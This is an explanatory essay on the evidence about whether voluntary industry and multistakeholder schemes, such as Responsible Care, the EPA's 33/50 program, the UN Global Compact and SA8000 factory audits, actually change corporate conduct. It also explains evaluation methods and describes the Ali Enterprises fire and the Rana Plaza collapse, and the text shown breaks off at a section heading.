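# Do multistakeholder voluntary initiatives change corporate behavior? The evidence and what it implies for AI safety pledges

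## What are multistakeholder voluntary initiatives, and how can their effects be measured?

A multistakeholder initiative is a voluntary scheme in which companies and at least one other group, such as civil society organizations, unions or governments, set or oversee standards of company conduct. Most of the international ones date from the late 1990s and the 2000s. Campaigners had spent years documenting sweatshops, deforestation and corruption in the supply chains of large companies, and governments had done little to regulate those companies across borders. The schemes that followed cover timber, palm oil, clothing, mining and freedom of expression online. More recently, AI companies have made safety pledges, some alone and some with governments. It is hard to tell whether such promises cause companies to change what they do, mainly because companies choose whether to join.

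Multistakeholder voluntary initiatives have no agreed definition. *The New Regulators* (2017), a survey by the nonprofit MSI Integrity and the Duke Human Rights Center, counted only schemes that met five tests: the main decision-making body included more than one kind of group, the scheme set standards for its members, joining was optional, the standards applied in more than one country, and the subject was business or government conduct on a matter of public concern. Forty-five schemes met all five, with over 9,000 companies among their members. "Voluntary" refers only to the decision to join, and a company that has joined may face rules it must follow.

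*Multi-Stakeholder Initiatives on Sustainability* (de Bakker, Rasche and Ponte, 2019), a review of 293 articles, distinguishes schemes that certify from schemes that only state principles. For Forest Stewardship Council certification, auditors inspect sites against fixed rules before the wood can carry a label. The UN Global Compact asks companies to sign up to broad principles but does not verify that they follow them.

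Several similar arrangements are often grouped with multistakeholder initiatives. Under industry self-regulation, companies or their trade association write and run the scheme alone, as the chemical industry does with its Responsible Care program. A single company can also write a code for itself or its suppliers. The clothing retailer Gap, for example, has labor standards for the factories that make its clothes. Governments also design voluntary programs and invite firms to join. In 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) launched the 33/50 program, named for its targets of cutting releases of 17 toxic chemicals by 33 percent by the end of 1992 and 50 percent by the end of 1995. Firms joined by writing a letter that promised a reduction of any size.

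Pledges that companies sign jointly with governments most closely resemble what Coglianese and Nash (2016), in *Motivating Without Mandates*, call negotiated agreements, where the two sides work out the terms together. Chile made such agreements with firms in a range of industries, with clear targets, deadlines and sanctions, but a joint pledge may have none of those. The categories also overlap, since a negotiated agreement is effectively a multistakeholder initiative if the government goes on to help oversee the standard.

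### From promise to outcome

A fully equipped scheme has a standard, membership rules, monitoring, sanctions for members who break the rules, public disclosure of the results, and a complaints procedure for outsiders. Few schemes have all of these. Of the 45 that MSI Integrity and the Duke Human Rights Center surveyed, 41 checked whether members complied, and 38 of those required audits or assessments by a third party, meaning neither the company nor the scheme's own staff (though the company may still pay for them). Thirty-five could punish a member, for instance by expulsion. Only 15 of the 41 that checked compliance required members' results to be public, and 40 percent of all the schemes took complaints from outsiders. MSI Integrity's later report, *Not Fit-for-Purpose* (2020), counted complaint procedures in 27 of 40 schemes, though its list of schemes was somewhat different.

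These numbers come from the schemes' own websites and show only that a part exists. A scheme with the power to expel members may never have expelled anyone.

Several steps separate a company's promise from any benefit. Suppose a clothing brand makes a promise by signing a code against forced overtime. It then adopts a policy by writing a limit on working hours into its rules for suppliers. Conduct changes only if factory managers actually send people home on time, and the outcome, in this case fewer exhausted or injured workers, depends on that change. Any of these steps can fail. For example, if the brand keeps placing rush orders, its suppliers have a reason to ignore the limit.

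Schemes mostly publish information about the first two steps, because it is easy to collect. Harrison's *Challenges in Evaluating Voluntary Environmental Programs* cites a 1997 European Commission study of 137 voluntary agreements. Of these, 118 did not require firms to report their monitoring results, and 47 did not require monitoring at all. MSI Integrity found that schemes often present the number of factories audited or countries covered as their "impact". In the previous five years, only 5 of the 20 oldest schemes had directly measured their effects on the people they were meant to protect.

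Membership is unreliable even as a rough sign of good conduct, as the EPA's Performance Track program illustrates. The program gave public recognition and lighter oversight to facilities that promised to go beyond what the law required, and it had about 575 members at its peak in 2008. According to Coglianese and Nash, the agency's inspector general found that some members had more violations and toxic releases than the average for their sector, and that many had not kept their commitments. Coglianese and Nash treat a program's total effect as the number of firms that join multiplied by the average change in each, so recruiting more firms has no effect if the average change is zero.

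Published policies have the same weakness, and companies' own reports of progress often do too. Participants in a US government register of greenhouse gas cuts selectively reported reductions while their emissions rose. Vidovic and Khanna (2011) expected similar bias for other pollutants, so their study of 33/50 used the emissions reports that facilities must file by law, whether or not they join a voluntary program.

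### What would have happened anyway

Measuring a scheme's effect is harder than collecting good data on conduct. The effect is the difference between what members did and what they would have done without the scheme. Nobody can observe what they would have done, which is called the counterfactual, so evaluators have to estimate it from the behavior of non-members.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the members of a scheme cut their emissions by 20 percent over five years. The scheme's managers could announce a 20 percent cut, and it would be true. But non-members in the same industry cut theirs by 18 percent over the same five years, perhaps because fuel became more expensive. If members would have followed the same path on their own, the scheme can take credit for the rest:

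20 percent − 18 percent = 2 percentage points.

The difference-in-differences method compares the change over time among participants with the change among non-participants, so that anything affecting both groups equally cancels out.

The 33/50 program is a real example of an estimated effect shrinking in this way. Releases of its 17 chemicals fell by 55 percent between 1988 and 1995, beating the target, and many people cited the program as a success. But Harrison found that more than a quarter of the fall came before the program started and was counted because the EPA had chosen 1988 as its baseline. From 1990 to 1995, participants cut their releases by 55 percent as well, while non-participants cut theirs by 36 percent. Applied to participants' releases, that 19-point gap equals about 11 percent of all releases in 1990, and Harrison thinks the program's true contribution was even smaller.

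The reason is selection effects, which are differences between members and non-members that existed before joining and that an evaluator can mistake for effects of the scheme. Firms that were already planning to cut emissions have good reason to sign up and take the credit. The pressures from regulators, customers or its own managers that lead a firm to join also lead it to clean up. The bias can also run the other way. Harrison mentions an argument from the energy conservation programs of the 1970s that those who join would have done the least without help. If so, comparing them with non-members makes a program look less effective than it was.

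Even the 2-point difference in the invented example may not be the scheme's effect. In the five years before the scheme began, its future members might have cut emissions by 6 percent and the other firms by 3 percent. If that 3-point lead would have continued without the scheme, the members would have cut emissions by 21 percent anyway, and the scheme's effect is minus 1 point. If the two earlier figures were reversed, the effect would be plus 5 points.

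When members and non-members differ in size, the estimated effect also depends on a guess about whether the two groups would otherwise have made the same cut in tons or in percent. For example, the average member might start at 100 tons and cut 20, while the average non-member starts at 50 and cuts 9. If members would otherwise have cut the same number of tons as non-members, the scheme saved 11 tons per member. If they would have cut the same percentage, 18%, they would have ended at 82 tons instead of 80, and the scheme saved 2 tons.

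Economists call this guess the parallel trends assumption. It holds that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the scheme. As Wang, Sant'Anna and colleagues (2026) explain in *Omitted Variable Bias in Difference-in-Differences Designs*, no one can test this assumption, because no one can observe how members would have changed otherwise. Evaluators usually check whether the groups were changing at a similar rate before the scheme began, which helps, but the groups can still diverge later for reasons unrelated to it. In the paper's example, teenage employment in US counties where the state raised its minimum wage in 2007 fell by an estimated 3.66 percent relative to other counties with similar characteristics. But the same comparison already showed a fall of 3.8 percent in 2006. If that earlier trend continued, it would account for the entire estimate. Wang and colleagues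 suggest that researchers report how strong a hidden difference between the groups would have to be to overturn a result.

Other methods address the selection problem more directly. The World Bank's *Research design for impact evaluation* describes the main ones, each of which depends on its own assumption.

Matching pairs each member with non-members that are similar in, for example, size, industry and past emissions. This removes recorded differences but not unrecorded ones, such as how much managers care about the issue. The World Bank does not rate matching after the fact as strong evidence, partly because researchers can try different matching models until they get the answer they want.

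An instrumental variable is something that leads firms to join a scheme but doesn't affect their conduct in any other way, such as an invitation mailed to firms at random. If (inventing numbers again) an invitation raises the share of firms that join from 10 to 30 percent, and invited firms end up with emissions 1 percent lower on average than uninvited ones, only the 20 percent of firms that joined because of the invitation can have produced that difference. The effect on those firms is therefore 1 divided by 0.2, or 5 percent. This method assumes that the invitation affects conduct only by getting firms to join, which no test can prove. The estimates also become very imprecise when the invitation has little effect on whether firms join.

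Audits with a pass mark make regression discontinuity possible. If the mark is 70, factories that score 69 and 71 are nearly the same, but only the first faces the consequences of failing. Comparing their later behavior isolates the effect of those consequences. *Cooperation and punishment in managing social performance* (2025) applied this design to Gap's suppliers and found that some of the company's responses, though not all, raised suppliers' chances of passing labor audits by 22 percentage points. The result holds only for factories near the cutoff. It also depends on nobody being able to manipulate scores to move a factory across the cutoff, which is a strong assumption when the factory pays the auditor.

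A randomized trial assigns treatment by chance, so the groups differ beforehand only by luck. Boudreau (2024), in *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law*, worked with 29 clothing companies that had committed to make their suppliers in Bangladesh set up the worker safety committees required by local law. The companies enforced the rule first at a randomly chosen group of the 84 factories in the trial, and enforcement improved both compliance and measures of safety. This is about as strong as evidence on the subject gets. Because the trial randomized factories rather than companies, it shows how enforcement affects suppliers. It doesn't show whether joining an initiative changes a brand's behavior, since all 29 companies had already chosen to take part and researchers can't randomly assign companies to volunteer.

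All of these designs need data on firms outside the scheme or the treatment, which often don't exist. The EPA never collected data on emissions trends among non-members of Performance Track. Coglianese points out in *Rethinking the Value of Voluntary Environmental Programs* that the agency could therefore never show that the program had led to improvements firms would not have made anyway.

### When the numbers mislead

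A scheme that is starting to work can appear to be failing if it is judged only by the number of reported violations, because better auditing can uncover more of them. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues studied pollution audits in India, where plants chose and paid their own auditors. The auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, but the true share was 59 percent, and many of the false readings were just below the limit. In a randomized experiment, some plants instead got randomly assigned auditors who were paid from a central fund and subject to surprise re-checks. According to a summary by 3ie, which funds impact evaluations, the new audits showed many more plants over the limit, and those plants reduced their pollution.

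The law required these audits, but auditors whose clients can replace them have the same reason to be lenient in a voluntary scheme. The problem also arises in human rights research. In *Information Effects and Human Rights Data*, Clark and Sikkink advise extra caution with summary scores of abuse because the information behind the scores has improved over time. Researchers can avoid the problem by using a measure of conduct that doesn't change when the scheme begins, such as independent emissions readings at the chimney.

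Leakage, by contrast, makes a scheme look better than it is. It occurs when harm moves to places, firms or products that the scheme does not cover, as when a company certifies one forest and clears another. Leakage also distorts the comparison group. In the invented example, members and non-members might both have cut emissions by 19 percent without the scheme. If customers respond to the scheme by shifting some of their dirtiest orders from members to non-members, members might cut emissions by 20 percent and non-members by only 18. Difference-in-differences would still give an effect of 2 points, but if the two groups are the same size, total emissions would be the same as without the scheme.

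Harm can also shift from one category to another within the same factory. Harrison describes concerns that plants in the United States and Canada relabeled waste so that they no longer had to report it to the public registers of toxic releases. In Canada, reported releases at industrial sites fell by 30 percent by weight between 1993 and 1998 but rose by 9 percent when weighted by toxicity.

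## Do firms behave better after joining a program that has no penalties?

Since 1987 the United States has required manufacturing plants to report their releases of more than two hundred toxic chemicals each year to a public register, the Toxics Release Inventory. Researchers can therefore compare members of a voluntary program with non-members on the same measure. This is possible in few industries anywhere, which is why so much of the evidence on programs without penalties comes from two American programs of around 1990, the chemical industry's Responsible Care and the EPA's 33/50.

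### Responsible Care

In 1984 gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killing thousands of people and damaging the reputation of the whole US chemical industry. The share of Americans with a favorable view of the industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. The industry's own polls showed that people didn't distinguish one chemical company from another unless they lived within a few miles of a plant, so no company could repair its reputation alone. In October 1989 the industry's trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association (now the American Chemistry Council), adopted Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership. One of its stated reasons was to avoid costly government intervention (Lenox 2004, *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*).

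The program had ten guiding principles and six codes, with over 100 management practices in total. They covered pollution, process safety, workers' health, emergency planning, distribution, and the handling of products by suppliers and customers. The codes described what companies should do but set no targets for results. The pollution code, for example, included "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying an amount, and a company could have met it by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. No outsider had to check these reports until the association introduced third-party certification in the 2000s. One board member called the association's approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Its stated policy was to expel companies that persistently ignored the codes, but it expelled none in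 the first decade.

Many economists expected a program without penalties to fail, because a company could take the good publicity and leave the expensive work to others. Other scholars thought informal pressure could replace penalties. They expected that chief executives would be embarrassed to lag behind their peers, managers would absorb new norms, and companies would teach each other cheaper ways to cut waste.

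King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested these predictions on 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms, using data from 1987 to 1996. They first weighted each chemical by its toxicity, since a pound of arsenic does far more harm than a pound of isopropyl alcohol. The weight is 1 divided by the size of accidental spill, in pounds, that triggers an emergency report to the government. That threshold is 1 pound for arsenic and 5,000 for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counts 5,000 times as much. Then, for each branch of the industry in each year, they estimated how much a plant of a given size would normally emit:

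relative emissions = actual emissions − emissions predicted from size and branch.

When the program began, members were larger and better known than non-members, and dirtier by this measure. From 1990 to 1996, members' relative emissions improved more slowly than those of non-members, even after King and Lenox allowed for differences in size, visibility and starting point. The gap was not large, at about a ninth of the standard deviation of firms' yearly changes.

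It also lost statistical significance with fixed effects, a technique that removes any permanent difference between firms by giving each its own baseline. This result is hard to interpret because only the few companies that joined or left the program between 1990 and 1996 provide information about its effect.

King and Lenox also compared emission cuts before and after the program began. After 1990, non-members' yearly cuts grew by about 11 percentage points, while members' grew by only about 2. This difference remained significant with fixed effects. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have drawn critics' attention to the companies outside it. If so, the program changed non-members' behavior too, which makes them a poor guide to what members would have done without it. Members did get cleaner in absolute terms, while the industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly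 half.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, dealt with self-selection more directly, through instrumental variables. They used the fact that a company joins as a whole. If local rules force Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining Responsible Care costs Dow less, because it already has to do some of the work. If Dow joins, its plant in Louisiana becomes a member too, although nothing has changed in Louisiana. Conditions at a company's other plants can therefore predict membership without directly affecting pollution at the plant in question. This assumption fails if what Dow learns in New Jersey also makes it cheaper to cut pollution in Louisiana. The method isn't available for companies with a single plant, so they also used membership in the trade association before Responsible Care existed and the share of other plants in the same line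 of business that belonged.

The final version of the study, published in 2013, covered 3,278 plants belonging to 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001. Toxicity-weighted pollution was an estimated 15.9 percent higher at members' plants than at comparable plants of non-members. The average plant was cutting its pollution by 4 percent a year, so membership set plants back about four years. But an earlier version, with 2,735 plants, had a much smaller main estimate of about a 5 percent rise in air pollution per employee, with a 95 percent confidence interval from a 2 percent cut to a 12 percent rise. The difference between the two versions makes the size of the harm uncertain, but neither supports the idea that membership reduced pollution by a meaningful amount.

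### How membership could make pollution worse

Dirty companies joined the program, but this selection effect doesn't show that the program made them dirtier. Joining would make a company dirtier only if it weakened the company's reasons to clean up.

King and Lenox describe how a voluntary program can hide the worst companies. Companies under pressure would normally respond in different ways, and outsiders could tell from their responses which ones were serious. When they all adopt the same program, outsiders can no longer tell them apart. A member sued over pollution can also argue that it followed accepted industry practice. Regulators may also watch members less closely, as Innes and Sam (2008) found for companies that joined the 33/50 program.

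Managers may also treat membership as a substitute for spending on pollution control. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found that the program significantly reduced pollution per employee at only about 1 percent of members' plants and increased it at many more. The program did less harm at plants that had been dirtier to begin with, perhaps because they had the most to learn from other members. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger say their design can't establish which of these mechanisms was at work.

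A deeper problem is that the companies were protecting a shared reputation. Fishermen who agree to limit their catch lose their own fish if the agreement fails, but a chemical company loses little from its own pollution unless people find out and blame the industry. Its trade association can therefore serve it by improving the public's view of chemicals without cleaning the air around the plant. I expect the same temptation in any scheme that an industry sets up after a scandal.

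### Accidents under the same program

The same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, reached a very different result for industrial accidents. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, they combined government accident records with data on 2,963 chemical plants from 1988 to 2001. They counted the 304 accidents that killed at least one person or put at least three in the hospital. Members' plants had 1.59 such accidents per 100 plants a year, compared with 1.12 for non-members. But members may have run more dangerous plants to begin with, so the economists again used an instrumental variable.

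This time the instrument was the share of a company's toxic releases that fell under strict federal rules on hazardous air pollutants. A company that had to cut those releases by law could join Responsible Care at little extra cost. The equipment needed to cut them, such as an incinerator for exhaust gases, does little to prevent explosions or falls. They estimated that membership reduced accidents at members' plants from 4.31 to 1.32 per 100 plants a year, or by 69 percent. For accidents that involved process safety or violations related to the program's codes, the estimated reduction was 86 percent.

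These estimates are fragile. They are significant only at the 10 percent level, and the estimate for fatal accidents isn't significant at all. They are also inconsistent. They imply that without the program, members would have had 6.70 accidents per 100 plants a year related to process safety or the codes, but only 4.31 accidents of every kind, even though the second figure should include the first. Matching members' plants with similar plants outside the program gave a reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants a year, less than a quarter of the main estimate. Membership may well have prevented accidents, but probably fewer than 69 percent of them.

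If the difference between accidents and pollution is real, the most likely reason is money. An explosion destroys a company's own equipment, raises its insurance costs and exposes it to lawsuits. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran argue that safety also improves when senior managers give it more attention. Responsible Care made chief executives sign safety reports and answer to their peers at regional meetings. Workers have their own reasons to cooperate. Cutting toxic releases often requires new equipment or a redesigned production process, and the company may gain nothing from it, since the law didn't limit several of the chemicals on the register. On this account, a program without penalties can only prompt companies to make changes that are already in their financial interest.

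The nuclear industry's program had stronger enforcement. King and Lenox note that the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which US nuclear operators set up to police their own safety, twice gave the federal regulator its assessment of a member. In one of those cases, the regulator ordered a shutdown.

### The 33/50 program

Unlike Responsible Care, the EPA's 33/50 program had numerical targets, but they applied to the country as a whole. The program covered 17 chemicals, including benzene, mercury, lead and several industrial solvents. Nearly 1,300 companies joined. They were only 13 percent of those eligible but accounted for more than 60 percent of the releases. The EPA offered them certificates and publicity, and promised not to penalize companies that refused to join or missed their goals.

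The EPA's final record of the program (1999) lists 779 companies whose pledges it could measure against 1988 releases, and 186 of them missed their pledges. As a group, these companies had promised to cut their releases by about half. They cut them by 14 percent, all before the program started, and their releases rose slightly between 1990 and 1995.

The overall figures looked much better, with participants cutting their releases by 64 percent from 1988 to 1995 and non-participants by 40 percent. An early statistical study by Khanna and Damon (1999) also concluded that the program reduced pollution. Congress's auditors, like Harrison, were more cautious. According to GAO's *Toxic Substances* (1994), 40 percent of the reductions reported by then predated the program, and 26 percent came from companies outside it.

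The yearly rates below, calculated from the releases the EPA reports for 1988, 1990 and 1995, show why prior trends matter so much here.

| Average cut per year | Participants | Non-participants | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988–1990, before the program | 10.8% | 3.6% | 7.2 points |
| 1990–1995, during the program | 14.6% | 8.5% | 6.1 points |

Participants and non-participants both sped up after 1990, but the participants' lead didn't grow. *Can voluntary pollution prevention programs fulfill their promises?* (Vidovic and Khanna, 2007) reached a similar conclusion from a sample of firms in 19 industry groups, and attributed the decline between 1991 and 1995 to a trend independent of the program.

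A comparison of chemicals gives results more favorable to the program. From 1988 to 1990, releases of the 17 targeted chemicals fell by 15 percent, compared with 14 percent for the others on the register. Over the next five years, releases of the targeted chemicals fell by 47 percent, compared with 25 percent for the others. However, other policies could explain much of the steeper fall. The Montreal Protocol, an international treaty, was forcing companies to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, including 1,1,1-trichloroethane, whose releases fell by 88 percent between 1988 and 1995. Congress had also classed the program's chemicals as hazardous air pollutants in 1990, which gave companies reason to expect stricter rules.

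In their later study, Vidovic and Khanna looked only at companies that had joined. Among 2,034 of these companies' plants, those that had made their own commitments to the EPA did not reduce their releases more than those that hadn't. This is good evidence that a plant's own commitment made little difference, but weaker evidence about the program, since a company could keep its pledge by cutting pollution at plants that had made no commitment.

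Other researchers still find benefits. *Inducing pollution prevention adoption* reports that participants were 38 percent more likely than non-participants to adopt practices that prevent pollution at its source, and that releases fell where they adopted them. These benefits could outlast the program, because a company that has redesigned a process has little reason to change it back.

Hoang, McGuire and Prakash (2016), in *Is there Life after Death?*, followed about 20,000 plants until 2013, eighteen years after the 33/50 program ended. Using difference-in-differences, they estimated that participation lowered toxicity-weighted releases of the targeted chemicals by 25 percent during the program, 33 percent from 1996 to 2004 and 28 percent from 2005 to 2013. When they used an instrumental variable, the estimated reductions were larger, at 66 percent during the program and over 90 percent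 afterwards.

There is good reason to doubt the larger numbers. The instrument was whether a plant's parent company was among the first 600 that the EPA invited. Hoang and colleagues say the agency chose these companies for their rank in *Fortune* magazine, not for their emissions, but according to the EPA's final record, it chose them because they had the largest releases. Heavy polluters may have cut more than others for reasons other than the program, such as public pressure, and that would make the instrument invalid.

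The results for chemicals outside the program raise doubts about the smaller numbers too. In 2005–2013, the difference-in-differences estimate for those chemicals was a 58 percent reduction, twice the effect on the chemicals the program targeted. Hoang and colleagues interpret this as a spillover from new habits and technology. It could equally mean that the companies that joined differed from the others and would have become cleaner anyway.

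### The UN Global Compact

The Global Compact, which the United Nations launched in 2000, requires even less of its members. Its principles cover human rights, labor, the environment and corruption, and members publish a yearly report on their progress. The Compact has removed thousands of companies for failing to report, but it sets no minimum level of performance.

Berliner and Prakash (2015), in *"Bluewashing" the Firm?*, compared members and non-members of the UN Global Compact among almost 3,000 US firms between 2000 and 2010. Members improved on superficial measures of their human rights and environmental conduct but did worse than non-members on costly, fundamental measures. It is harder here than for chemical plants to rule out that the firms that chose to join already differed from those that didn't, and no public register records companies' respect for human rights as one does their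 toxic releases. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if companies joined for the UN's good name and made only the changes that cost little.

Defenders of the Compact say this judges it by the wrong standard. John Ruggie, a political scientist who helped design it as a UN official, described it in 2001 as a learning network, not a code of conduct. Companies would share what they had tried, unions and civil society groups would discuss it with them, and good practices would gradually replace bad ones. Penalties could hinder this, since a company that expects punishment has a reason to stay out or hide its problems.

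Responsible Care, which also ran many workshops for sharing good practice, shows that learning may not change conduct even over time. Useful lessons can also spread to companies that never joined, in which case comparing members with non-members would understate the Compact's effect. But these spillovers would only narrow the gap between the two groups, not explain why members did worse.

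## Why did factory audits miss fatal dangers and labor abuses?

Responsible Care and the UN Global Compact largely left companies to report on themselves. From the late 1990s, clothing brands went further by writing codes of conduct for their suppliers, and private firms began inspecting the factories. These inspections, known as social audits, have become a large business. The German firm TÜV Rheinland alone carried out about 10,000 in 2018. Yet two of the clothing industry's deadliest disasters, in Karachi in 2012 and near Dhaka in 2013, struck factories that auditors had visited within the previous year.

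### How a social audit works

Either a brand or a factory can order an audit. A brand that wants to check its suppliers chooses which factories to inspect, and either pays for the audits or makes the suppliers pay. Factories hire auditors themselves when they want to be certified, which they often do because many brands buy only from certified factories.

SA8000, which the New York nonprofit Social Accountability International (SAI) created in 1997, is reputed to be one of the strictest certificates. Pakistan Today's *Inspectors certified factory as safe before disaster* reports that SAI gets much of its money from corporations. Commercial auditing firms, not SAI, inspect the factories. A related organization accredits these firms, which compete for the factories' business. Many factories also hire a consultant, who prepares them for the audit and chooses the auditing firm.

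Factories get several weeks' notice of an announced audit. Type Investigations' *The Factory Oversight Industry Protects Profits Not People* (2020) describes the usual order of an SA8000 visit, based on interviews with dozens of auditors, consultants, managers and workers in India. The auditors tour the factory in the morning. After lunch they read records such as attendance sheets, wage slips and lists of workers trained in fire safety. Later in the afternoon they interview workers about pay, hours, harassment and unions. Each part should help check the others. For example, a worker may mention a 12-hour day that the factory kept out of its books.

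Auditors work from a checklist. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) describes a large auditing firm's checklist, which had 28 yes-or-no items on health and safety, including locked exits and missing evacuation plans. Eight of the 28 items concerned toilets.

The auditors then write a report. If they found violations, there is usually a corrective action plan listing what the factory must fix, and auditors may return to check whether it has done so. The report goes to whoever paid for the audit, and workers have no right to see it.

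### The fire at Ali Enterprises

Ali Enterprises made clothes in Karachi, mostly for the German discount retailer KiK. On August 20, 2012, the Italian inspection company RINA gave it an SA8000 certificate. Three weeks later, on September 11, the factory burned down and more than 250 people died.

Clean Clothes Campaign's *Time Line of the Ali Enterprises Case* reports that a federal inquiry found no fire alarms in the building. The inquiry also found that two exits on the second floor were permanently locked and that grids on the windows kept people from climbing out. An illegally built wooden mezzanine burned quickly and blocked the stairs. Forensic Architecture, a research group at Goldsmiths, University of London, later simulated the fire and concluded that a working alarm alone would have saved many lives.

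All of these hazards fell within the audit's scope, since SA8000 requires a safe workplace and effective steps to prevent accidents. But RINA had never visited the factory. It had subcontracted the audit to a local firm, RI&CA, which had no accreditation for SA8000 and approved an unusually high share of the factories it inspected in Pakistan. RI&CA's auditors came in June and July. Survivors said managers had threatened to fire them if they didn't lie to auditors about working conditions.

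RINA maintained that the factory had met the standard at the time of the audit and that conditions had changed substantially in the two months before the fire. That could explain a locked door, but SAI's own investigation found that the auditors had missed or ignored obvious dangers and accepted fire-training records that were evidently fake. The factory also employed hundreds more people than RINA had reported, and former workers testified that the photographs in the audit report were at least six years old.

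SAI had received a warning about RINA from Kishore Sharfudeen, a former lawyer who audited factories for the company in southern India. After RINA fired him in 2010, he sent SAI dozens of audit reports and internal messages. He alleged, among other things, that RINA deliberately undercounted the workers at its clients' factories. SA8000 requires fewer days of inspection for a smaller workforce, so undercounting made audits cheaper. SAI raised the problem with RINA but cleared the company of wrongdoing in October 2011, eleven months before the fire.

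After the fire, SAI banned subcontracted audits in Pakistan and sent inspectors on unannounced fire-safety visits to the factories it had certified there. RINA stopped SA8000 audits in Pakistan but continued them in other countries. Walsh and Greenhouse (2012) reported in *Certified Safe, a Factory in Karachi Still Quickly Burned* that the factory owners' lawyer cited the certificate in their defense.

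### The collapse of Rana Plaza

Rana Plaza, an eight-story building near Dhaka, Bangladesh, collapsed in April 2013, killing 1,134 people. It had five clothing factories on its upper floors, and the owner had added some of those floors illegally. At least two auditing firms had inspected factories there before the collapse.

TÜV Rheinland audited one of them, Phantom Apparel, in June 2012 for a member of the Business Social Compliance Initiative, a business association with its own code of conduct. After the collapse, the firm said the association's audit system did not cover fire and building safety, according to Human Rights Watch's *Germany Paved Way Revamping Social Audits Italy Should Follow* (2018). Yet its auditors had described the building's construction quality as good. If they were not there to assess the structure, they had no basis for that judgment, and a buyer could easily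 have taken it as reassurance. ECCHR's *More for show than safety*, by a Berlin legal group that filed a complaint about the audit, argues that the auditors also failed to report child labor and forced overtime, which social audits are supposed to catch.

The French firm Bureau Veritas audited another of the factories, New Wave, in 2011 and 2012 for Loblaw, Canada's largest retailer, which sold New Wave's clothes under its Joe Fresh label. Doorey (2025) writes in *Lost in Translation* that Loblaw could have ordered a structural audit but chose the "basic" version. Loblaw's chairman later acknowledged that the company's audits did not cover structural integrity and that this had exposed workers to "unacceptable risk". An Ontario appeal court accepted that Bureau Veritas had never agreed to inspect the structure (Law Times' *No duty of care on service provider to third party*).

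This defense is sound as an account of what the auditors had agreed to do, but it doesn't explain why nobody acted on what they did report. In 2011 Bureau Veritas told Loblaw that a seventh story was under construction, and sent photographs of illegally built floors jutting out over the original building. Over the two audits it listed 30 violations of Loblaw's code, some of them "major", including New Wave's failure to produce a business license. Loblaw followed up on none of them. It also had reason to worry about the building, because clothing factories in multistory buildings without proper permits had collapsed in Bangladesh in 2005, killing 65 people, and in 2006, killing 22.

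A longer checklist might have saved lives at Rana Plaza, and the binding agreement that many brands signed after the collapse paid for structural repairs. But a longer checklist would have made little difference at Ali Enterprises, because the standard already covered the hazards and the auditors passed the factory anyway.

### How a bad factory gets a good report

An audit's scope can also exclude whole workplaces. In 2013, The New York Times' *Fast and Flawed Inspections of Factories Abroad* reported that inspectors at a factory in Guangdong, China, had approved the production of more than $2 million of goods for Walmart. Workers were sewing all of the goods at a different factory, which had not gone through Walmart's certification.

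Auditors rarely examine the brand's buying practices. Mark Anner, a labor relations scholar at Penn State, surveyed workers and managers in Vietnam, Bangladesh and India. He concluded that buyers' low prices, rushed deadlines and erratic orders contribute directly to forced overtime and very low wages. So when an auditor reports forced overtime, the brand that ordered the audit may be a large part of the cause.

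Advance notice gives managers time to clear the exits and prepare the paperwork. SA8000's follow-up visits, then held every six months, were officially unannounced. But according to Sharfudeen and a former colleague, consultants often agreed on the dates with the auditors and changed them when a factory needed more time.

Sharfudeen also found that many factories' records were false. Some listed workers as attending fire training on days when the attendance sheets showed them absent. Others recorded eight-hour days at factories where he knew 12 hours was normal. He decided to accept false books as long as they looked perfect, because "if you ask for the real records, you couldn't pass any factory". SAI conceded in its 2016 guide for auditors that their failure to spot double bookkeeping had damaged the certificate's credibility.

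Worker interviews can fail to expose false records because they often take place in the factory, sometimes in view of managers who have told workers what to say. Sharfudeen watched colleagues ask little more than whether everything was fine at work. Workers may also choose to hide long hours because overtime brings their pay closer to what they need to live on. Three women at a factory that RINA had audited told a reporter about their 12-hour days only after she promised not to try to get the factory's certificate withdrawn.

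Even an auditor who sees through all this may have good reason to keep quiet. The factory or its consultant can hire a more lenient firm next time, and a consultant can move many other clients to that firm too. Three people in the industry said RINA paid consultants up to 10 percent of the audit revenue from each client they brought in. In January 2010 Sharfudeen failed a knitwear factory that had obstructed exits and missing fire extinguishers. His manager had passed the same factory six months earlier. The next day, a consultant complained about Sharfudeen to RINA's head office in India. RINA fired him that August, officially for low productivity.

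Auditors can also interpret a standard leniently. SA8000 requires factories to pay a living wage within two years of certification. In leaked reports on two factories in Tamil Nadu, India, auditors put the living wage at $60 and $80 a month, when the legal minimum wage was about $120. Both factories therefore seemed to be paying far more than SA8000 required. The Asia Floor Wage Alliance, a labor group, estimated a living wage in India at $390 a month.

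Subcontracting an audit, as happened at Ali Enterprises, puts another company between the scheme and the factory and makes it harder to hold anyone responsible for a bad audit.

Bad audits often go uncorrected because the reports are secret. Workers are the people most likely to notice a false report, but they can't read it. Other brands that buy from the factory can't see it either unless they paid for it. SAI and RINA refused to release the Ali Enterprises report even after the fire, citing confidentiality. ECCHR obtained a copy and showed it to survivors and former workers, who found it full of errors.

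Much of this evidence comes from campaigners and from an auditor RINA had dismissed, though emails and SAI's own findings support parts of his account. Clean Clothes Campaign's *Fig Leaf for Fashion* (2019) describes failures by other firms at the Hansae factory in Vietnam, where Bureau Veritas, SGS, UL, Elevate and others carried out more than 25 audits in 2015. When the Worker Rights Consortium, a labor monitoring group, investigated the next year, it found wage theft, forced overtime, excessive heat and the firing of pregnant workers, none of which the audits had exposed. But campaigners publicize failures, so cases like these can't show how often audits go wrong.

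### Which auditors report more violations?

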